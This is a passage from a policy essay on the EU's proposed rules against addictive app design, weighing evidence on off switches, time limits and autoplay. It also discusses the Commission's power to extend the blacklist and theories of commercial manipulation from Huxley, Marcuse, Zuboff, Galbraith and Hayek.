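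But if autoplay were off by default, some people who would enjoy it would never discover it, just as some who dislike it never find the switch when it is on. A default-off rule would also be awkward for new users of a video app, who would have nothing to scroll through.

Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in to such features. The figure leaves out respondents who didn't support action, and people who answer public consultations are not typical, so it is weak evidence of what most Europeans want.

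Her main worry is that the off switch will fail the way cookie banners did. European law required companies to ask before tracking people, but many companies made refusing tiresome, and users blamed the law. In a 2020 study of British websites, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that fewer than 12 percent of the consent notices they examined met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

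On paper, Article 29 of the proposal addresses this problem. It forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the rules on digital fairness, so a company that hid its off switch would commit a separate breach. But data protection law already required consent to be freely given when cookie banners spread. The French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept only in January 2022, more than three years after the EU's stricter data protection law took effect.

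### Whether off switches help

The best-known experiment on limiting one's own use is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. In 2020 they put a tracking app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults and paid some of them to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps about 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit.

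Another group received no payment but could set a daily limit for each app. Over 12 weeks, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. People with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. Using a model of these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use. By that estimate, people wanted to spend the other 69 percent of the time.

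The experiment supports giving people tools, but its tool was stronger than an ordinary off switch. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so participants could not raise it the moment they wanted more time. Some could postpone a limit after a wait, and others could not postpone it. The proposal's off switch would help less if users could reverse it instantly.

In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which was on by default but could be passed by entering a passcode. Internal documents revealed in 2024 through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky showed that, in TikTok's tests, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. This suggests that a protective default achieves little if people can easily dismiss it. In its preliminary findings against TikTok, the Commission also criticised the app's screen-time tools as too easy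 to dismiss.

Small obstacles can work better when people choose them. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues published a study of 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening a distracting app and then asks if they still want to. Users decided not to open the distracting app 36 percent of the time. By the sixth week they were also trying to open such apps 37 percent less often than in the first. They had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, so the results don't show what would happen if every phone came with it. But the results are encouraging for an off switch, which is also meant for people who want to cut down.

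Time limits are the most obvious tool, but not always the most effective. A 2023 field experiment by Laura Zimmermann and Michael Sobolev, with 112 participants, compared them with turning the phone's screen grey. The grey screen reduced phone use at once, while the limits had a smaller and slower effect. Neither produced an immediate improvement in well-being or academic performance.

The closest evidence on a single feature named in Article 17 comes from a study of autoplay on Netflix. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American subscribers and found that disabling autoplay shortened their viewing sessions and reduced how much they watched per day. The participants, who had not seen these results, disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. Their disagreement is a fairly good argument for an off switch over a ban, since a ban would take autoplay away from people who like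 it in order to help the rest. But Netflix and YouTube already had autoplay switches, so Article 17 might change little on services like these.

How much an off switch helps depends on how many people would use it. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, covering more than 73,000 people, and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with the preselected option, though the size of the effect varied a great deal. An off switch will therefore tend to reach people who are determined enough to look for it, and they may not be the people who need it most.

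An individual switch also cannot solve a problem that depends on what other people do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, users wanted $59 to leave alone, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Jolene Carter, in Chiang's story, has the same attitude to the beauty filter. Streaks shared by two friends pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because a girl who turns hers off also ends her friend's.

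Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on European platform law, argued that rules aimed at individual decisions cannot deal with addictive design, and it wanted some addictive practices blacklisted. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that switches help some people by a useful amount, particularly if they are hard to reverse on impulse, but leave most use unchanged. Whether that counts as failure depends partly on how much of the remaining use people regret.

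### Books, television and "compulsive" use

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, calls addictive design a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). Writing for ITIF, Patrick Grady objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He also argues that if an addictive feature is one that leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, the definition might cover books and television.

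Grady is right that the main diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction, though the World Health Organization's manual does include gaming disorder, which concerns video games. But a consumer law can protect people without a diagnosis, as it does when a pre-ticked box leads them to pay for a subscription. Most of the experiments on off switches measured how long people used their phones and didn't diagnose anyone, so they support a claim about self-control and habit, but not the stronger claim that the designs are addictive.

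The Commission expects the Act to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This figure includes the value of lost time, but an hour of scrolling is lost only if the person would rather have done something else. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this is true of a substantial minority of the hours.

Read literally, the foreseeability test covers a cliffhanger about as well as it covers autoplay, so it does not answer the point about books. A thriller writer who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger can foresee that some readers will stay up too late, and intends it. Broadcast television has also always started the next programme automatically.

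The Act's requirements are a better answer to Grady than its definition is. Article 17 requires a service to let people disable a feature and keep using the rest. People can turn off autoplay in a video app and still watch the same videos, but removing the suspense from a thriller would make it a different book. Most of the features that Article 17 recognises can be removed without changing the content, because they affect only when the next item arrives or what happens if someone stays away. A law confined to such features would not cover novels, and it would affect television only through things like a streaming service's countdown to the next episode.

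Personalised recommendations fit this distinction badly, as the American cases showed. Conversations with AI are even harder to fit, because if a chatbot encourages compulsive use by being warm and attentive, it isn't obvious which part a user should be able to switch off.

"Excessive" is the weakest word in the description because it is as vague as the "excessive impatience" that Rizzo and Whitman criticised. "Compulsive" is easier to test if it means people regularly continue longer than they intended. A reader who wanted one more chapter and read six might still count as compulsive, but researchers could at least compare the size of the effects. Domínguez de Olazábal uses nearly the same standard when she objects to companies testing how to keep people online "beyond our intentions".

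A broad definition also causes problems for people who want strong rules. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports on a study that used a 55-question checklist and found at least 40 addictive features each on Instagram and TikTok. Such a checklist doesn't show whether the features harm anyone. If all 40 needed a switch, the settings page would become the obstacle course that Domínguez de Olazábal fears.

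### Who can lengthen the blacklist

Vague terms matter more when officials can add to a law without a new vote. Under the 2005 directive, only the legislature could change the blacklist. The new Act would let the Commission add or modify entries on deceptive design by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given by the legislature. Parliament and the Council usually have two months to object, which they seldom do, and the measure takes effect if neither objects.

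Designers invent new tricks faster than legislatures pass laws. For this kind of reason, Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to update part of the blacklist, and they would extend it to the whole list, including entries on ordinary shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog questions whether the treaties allow such a power, since they let the Commission supplement a law but reserve its "essential elements" for the legislature. New York's highest court drew a similar line when it ruled that an appointed board could not limit the size of soft drinks.

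Banning a new kind of fake notification would apply a principle that Parliament and the Council had already approved. Banning endless scrolling would go further, because it would replace an off switch with a ban for every adult, when the legislature had debated only the switch. The text may not prevent this. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether the general prohibitions could already make some addictive features unlawful even if users can turn them off. She wants this clarified and hopes the answer will allow stricter enforcement, which Rizzo and Whitman would see as the first step on a slippery slope.

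*EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) describes, alongside the Act, a separate reform of cross-border enforcement that would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements. A company with €100 billion in sales could owe €6 billion. In these cross-border cases, the maximum fine that national authorities can impose would have to be at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. Facing fines this large, a cautious company may remove a harmless feature rather than argue about whether it is manipulative. ITIF expects enforcement to be arbitrary and inconsistent.

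The Commission would thus be able to lengthen the list, investigate a company and fine it. Voters do not elect the Commission directly, though Parliament approves its members and can dismiss them as a group. Companies can also challenge its fines in court, and they sometimes win. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's €1.06 billion fine against the chip maker Intel, and in 2024 it annulled a €1.49 billion fine against Google. The Soviet repertoire office, by contrast, answered to no court. But Intel waited 13 years for its ruling, and a company facing a similar wait would probably redesign its app long before the ruling came.

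The Act also applies mainly to business, because it covers practices between traders and consumers. A ministry could put streaks in a public health campaign, and a political party could build an endless feed, without breaking it. But public bodies can sometimes count as traders. In 2013 the EU's highest court held that a German public health insurer was one when it misled its members, and a state lottery that sells tickets through an app would probably be one too.

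Individual users have the least power to contest an addition to the blacklist. Under EU law, a company can challenge a ban on its own product much more easily than a customer who liked the product can. Someone who enjoyed a banned feature could complain to a member of the European Parliament or vote in the next election.

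## The claim that commercial manipulation is itself total control

People who object to the Commission's power over the blacklist worry about how regulators might use it, but other writers worry more about leaving persuasion unregulated. They argue that companies can gain the kind of hold over people's wishes that totalitarian governments tried to get by force. If they are right, a government that leaves advertisers and platforms alone is letting them control people in its place.

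### Control by pleasure

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known picture of such control. Its world government grows babies in bottles and sorts them into castes before birth. Nurses give lower-caste infants electric shocks when they reach for books or flowers, so that they will dislike both for life. Recorded voices tell sleeping children that they love new clothes. Adults enjoy sport, casual sex and soma, a drug that makes them happy and leaves no hangover. When some of them riot, the police spray soma into the air and play a soothing speech.

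The government also designs people's pleasures to keep the factories busy. It used to teach the lower castes to love flowers so that they would pay for trips to the countryside, but flowers are free. It now teaches them to hate nature but love country sports, which require elaborate equipment as well as transport.

In his essay collection *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley argued that this future had become more likely than the one in George Orwell's *1984*, where the government rules by fear. He thought that punishment stops people from doing something only for a while, whereas rewards are better at changing what they want to do.

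Huxley found early versions of these methods in American advertising. An advertiser looks for a common wish or fear, links it to the product with words or pictures, and lets customers feel that buying the product will fulfil the wish. His example was skin cream made from lanolin, a purified wool fat. The cream had some real virtues, but advertisers sold the hope of beauty instead, and women paid ten or twenty times what the cream was worth. He also quoted Clyde Miller, who had imagined the profits from conditioning ten million children to grow up "trained to buy your product, as soldiers are trained". Huxley pointed out that dictators could train children in the same way, and that American political parties had already begun to sell candidates like goods.

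Aldous Huxley thought advertising was less bad than dictatorship. He called the concentration of the press in a few big companies "economic censorship", but considered it less objectionable than state ownership. He feared that elections, parliaments and supreme courts would survive in name while a small elite managed everybody's opinions, which he called "a new kind of non-violent totalitarianism".

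Huxley proposed laws that would ban subliminal images in public places and on television, limit officials' right to play recordings to sleeping soldiers or prisoners, and stop political candidates from using irrational propaganda. The rules on subliminal images and sleep-teaching would restrict specific techniques, but the rule against irrational propaganda would require someone to judge each campaign's speeches. A government up for election could hardly do this fairly.

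His account also makes it too easy to conclude that people are captives. A prisoner held unlawfully by the state can ask a court for a writ of habeas corpus, but Huxley said there could never be a writ of "habeas mentem" for a captive mind, because victims of manipulation believe they are free and only other people can see that they are not. If so, nobody can refute the diagnosis by saying they feel free, and other evidence has to settle the matter. Some of Huxley's evidence was weak. He was writing soon after Vicary's press conference, before most of the experiments that showed how little subliminal messages do. He also thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within 20 years every overpopulated, underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule, but in 1977 India's voters removed a prime minister who had jailed her opponents.

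The government in the novel has no competitors. It runs the nurseries, the factories and the police, so a child who learns to love new clothes never hears anyone question that lesson. Real advertisers contradict one another, and parents, priests and teachers often contradict them all. Anyone who claims that commercial persuasion amounts to total control would have to explain how so many competing persuaders could have the same effect as a single one.

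### Marcuse on false needs

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher who left Germany when the Nazis took power, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that a society could be totalitarian without terror, through "the manipulation of needs by vested interests". He thought this could happen even in a country with several parties and many newspapers. Companies compete for customers, but in his view their products all promote the same way of life.

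In Marcuse's account, people stop resisting because they are satisfied. A typist is as attractively made up as her employer's daughter, and a worker watches the same television programme as his boss. Both have learned to want what the economy produces, and have to keep working to pay for it. Since they get what they want, a different society has little appeal, and anyone who refuses to go along seems neurotic. The authorities do not need to silence an opposition, because hardly anyone joins one.

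Marcuse distinguished true needs from false ones, which particular social interests impose on people to keep them down and which perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He thought false needs included most of the common needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend. In his view, a need could be false even if satisfying it was very pleasant and people identified with it completely. He accepted without qualification only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing at the standard a society can reach.

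Marcuse asked who could decide which needs are false. "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" he wrote. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves in the end, but only when they are free to do so, which people under manipulation are not. Yet he also said that no tribunal could rightly decide for them. People therefore can't tell which of their needs are false until they are free, and can't become free until they see that some of their needs are false. Marcuse asked how they could escape this circle by themselves but did not answer.

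A year later, in *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse went further and proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from movements that promoted aggressive policies or racial discrimination, or that opposed the extension of public services. Deciding which movements these were would require the kind of tribunal he had called reprehensible. Berlin had warned of rulers who override what people say they want in the name of those people's "real" selves, and such rulers could use Marcuse's theory as an excuse.

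Events also counted against Marcuse's picture of a society without effective opposition. The US Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in the year his book came out, after a decade of boycotts, sit-ins and marches. He did put some hope in people whom prosperity had left out, but the movement also won over many comfortable television viewers. The United States was also not totalitarian by Arendt's standard, because anyone there could publish a book like *One-Dimensional Man* or play chess for its own sake.

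Even so, Marcuse was right that people can sincerely want something and still have reason to object to how they came to want it. Smokers who regret starting are an example. But researchers know about that regret because they asked the smokers, whereas Marcuse was willing to call a need false even if the person who had it was happy with it.

### Zuboff's two kinds of power

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, thinks digital companies have gained a new kind of power over people, but she refuses to call it totalitarian. Zuboff (2019) writes in *New Labor Forum* that Google at first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. From about 2001 it also used them to predict which advertisements people would click on, and its annual revenue rose from $86 million to $3.2 billion in three years.

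In her account, companies then discovered that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. Her examples include the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, which steered players towards shops and restaurants that paid for the visits. She also cites the chief data scientist of a national chain of chemists, who said the technology could get customers to act differently, even if it worked on only 5 percent of them.

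In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff calls companies' power to record and steer behaviour "instrumentarian". She contrasts it with totalitarian power, which used violence to remake people from the inside. Stalin wanted writers to engineer souls, and the torturer in *1984* is not satisfied until his victim sincerely loves Big Brother. A company with instrumentarian power doesn't care whether its users love it or what they believe, as long as it can record their behaviour and steer it towards a sale. She thinks people who call this "digital totalitarianism" are preparing for the wrong danger, because they expect terror and lower their guard when none comes.

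Her model for the new power is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose work with pigeons helps explain loot boxes. Its characters live in a community where careful conditioning has made force unnecessary. In 1958, Huxley had listed the novel, with apparent approval, among proposals for living on a smaller and more human scale.

Zuboff's distinction explains why these companies give so much room to their own critics, which Marcuse's theory can't easily explain. But she probably overstates how well the steering works. If a technique changes what 5 percent of customers do, the other 95 percent do what they would have done anyway. The line between behaviour and belief is also less clear than she suggests, since a company that wants people to keep watching may end up showing them whatever makes them angry.

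Pettit's idea of domination describes the problem better than either of her labels. A company that can quietly change what a billion people see has power over them even if it uses that power kindly, and they have only a few ways to contest what it does. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) writes that "it is not possible to have both." So far democracies have had both, and the Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement with the American states suggest that they are not helpless.

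### Galbraith, Hayek and where wants come from

Economists had their own version of this dispute. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that much of production in a rich country satisfies wants that production itself creates, through advertising and the example of what other people own. He called this the dependence effect. He compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Finding him the shirts would make sense if the demons came on their own, but if he had bred them himself, he would do better to stop. Galbraith concluded that producing more consumer goods was no longer urgent and that the money would do more good in public services.

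Friedrich Hayek, an economist and a leading critic of socialism, replied in a 1961 essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He accepted that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them. But he said people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want the rest from other people. People did not want novels, for example, until someone had written one. Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not "original with myself", but thought it absurd to call the taste unimportant for that reason. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and few people consider this deceptive.

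Hayek also accused Galbraith of conflating two claims. He accepted that what people want depends partly on what producers offer, but argued that this does not mean any producer can determine what a particular customer will want, because rival producers, friends and neighbours also influence the customer. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine what customers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

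This reply refutes the claim that a want matters less because someone learned it, but it doesn't show that every way of instilling a want is equally acceptable. Someone who comes to love Trollope has read him and enjoyed things in the novels, and a teacher's efforts would probably have failed if the novels had been dull. The sleeping children in *Brave New World* learn to love new clothes without noticing anything good about them, and the recordings could just as well have taught them to love old ones. Douglas's test for mental interference separates these cases, because only the love of Trollope came from a process that responded to reasons.

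However, few tastes have such a respectable history. A woman may love Austen partly because her grandmother read the novels aloud to her, and she might have come to love a worse writer in the same way. Hardly anyone would deny that her love of Austen is her own, especially if she rereads the books at 40 and finds them funny. A want that began as conditioning can acquire good reasons later. It seems more useful to ask whether people would keep a want if they knew how they got it and, if not, whether they could give it up. Many smokers would not keep their desire for cigarettes if they had the choice, but they cannot give it up.

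Hayek's point about rival producers also applies better to brands than to whole types of product. If ten cigarette companies advertise, each may fail to win many smokers from the others, but together they can make smoking look attractive. In 2000 the economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduced smoking, while partial bans did little. The economist Jon Nelson later found no effect in similar data, so the size of this joint influence is uncertain. Competition can also make manipulation worse, as Yudkowsky argued about superstimuli.

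Cigarettes are therefore much closer to Hayek's exception than toothpaste is. Galbraith's larger conclusion would not follow even for cigarettes, because showing that companies created one want does not show that officials know how people should spend the money. And if people are born wanting only food, shelter and sex, as Hayek thought, they must also learn from others to want the public services Galbraith preferred.

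### A trap that users would pay to escape

Hayek's consumer can always choose between the available offers. But sometimes people want something that nobody can offer them individually, such as a university where no one uses TikTok. Economists call a product a trap if people use it because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether TikTok and Instagram are traps.

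They asked more than 1,000 American university students to put a price on giving up each app for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to people who had said they would accept that much. A student who would really leave for $50 but asked for $80 could therefore miss an offer of $60. The students priced leaving alone, leaving when the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to leave, and leaving together with every participant there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the average results:

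| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount with non-users included in the average | $43 | $9 |

An earlier version of the study put the TikTok figures for users at $59 and $28. In both versions, students appear to benefit from the app by the usual economic measure, since they want money to give it up. But much of that money would compensate them for being the only one to leave. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5 percent of students preferred a world without a maps app, which the researchers included for comparison.

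Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid something for everyone to leave, but only 46 percent of Instagram users. When the researchers asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok. Presumably some students wanted a month off rather than a permanent end. The participants were all students, whose social lives depend on a single campus more than most people's do. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have an interest in the idea, though the students had money at stake in their answers.

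The experiment partly solves Marcuse's problem of who may say which needs are false, because the users themselves said what they would prefer. It also suggests that he misidentified the problem, since these students do not seem deluded. Many know exactly why they use Instagram and would like to stop, but would be worse off if they quit while the others stayed.

### Whether a rule people want is paternalism

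Mill discussed a similar problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day for their current ten-hour wages. If one worker leaves after nine hours while the rest stay, that worker loses either the job or a tenth of their wages. Even if they all promise to stop at nine, each has a reason to break the promise. Mill said that a law limiting the hours might then be needed, "not to overrule the judgment of individuals" about their own interests, but to give effect to it. He offered this as an illustration and did not recommend the law, but it shows that he did not regard all such rules as paternalistic.

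Dworkin's second condition for paternalism is that the person has not consented, so a rule that everyone wants does not meet it. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. Unlike Dworkin's motorcyclist, many of them would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

Hardly any rule has everyone's consent. If a university blocked TikTok for a month, about 60 of every 100 users would get something they were willing to pay for, and the other 40 would not. The block might not be paternalism towards those 40 either, since its purpose would be to help other people. But then it would need a different justification, and the harm principle may not provide one. Posting party videos makes some non-users feel left out, but so does holding a party without inviting them, and Mill would hardly have considered either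 a harm that justifies compulsion.

Averages of what people would pay are also a poor substitute for consent. One student who would pay $100 to be rid of an app outweighs nine who would each pay $10 to keep it, and richer students can afford to offer more. A vote would count them equally, although the majority could still take away something the minority values. A government that says its people want a restriction should at least be able to point to such a vote or to evidence of this kind, which the Central Committee could not do when it announced what the Soviet people liked to listen to.

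Bursztyn and colleagues themselves doubt that banning social media for adults makes sense, because many people in their sample wanted the platforms to exist. They are more interested in measures that make it easier to stay away. Students could agree on evenings without phones. The keenest TikTok users would lose a few hours on the app, and the students could drop the agreement if it went badly. Regulators could also look at features that seem designed to punish people for not joining. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. If the companies had to show these to everyone, people who left would lose less, and those who enjoy the apps could keep using them as before.
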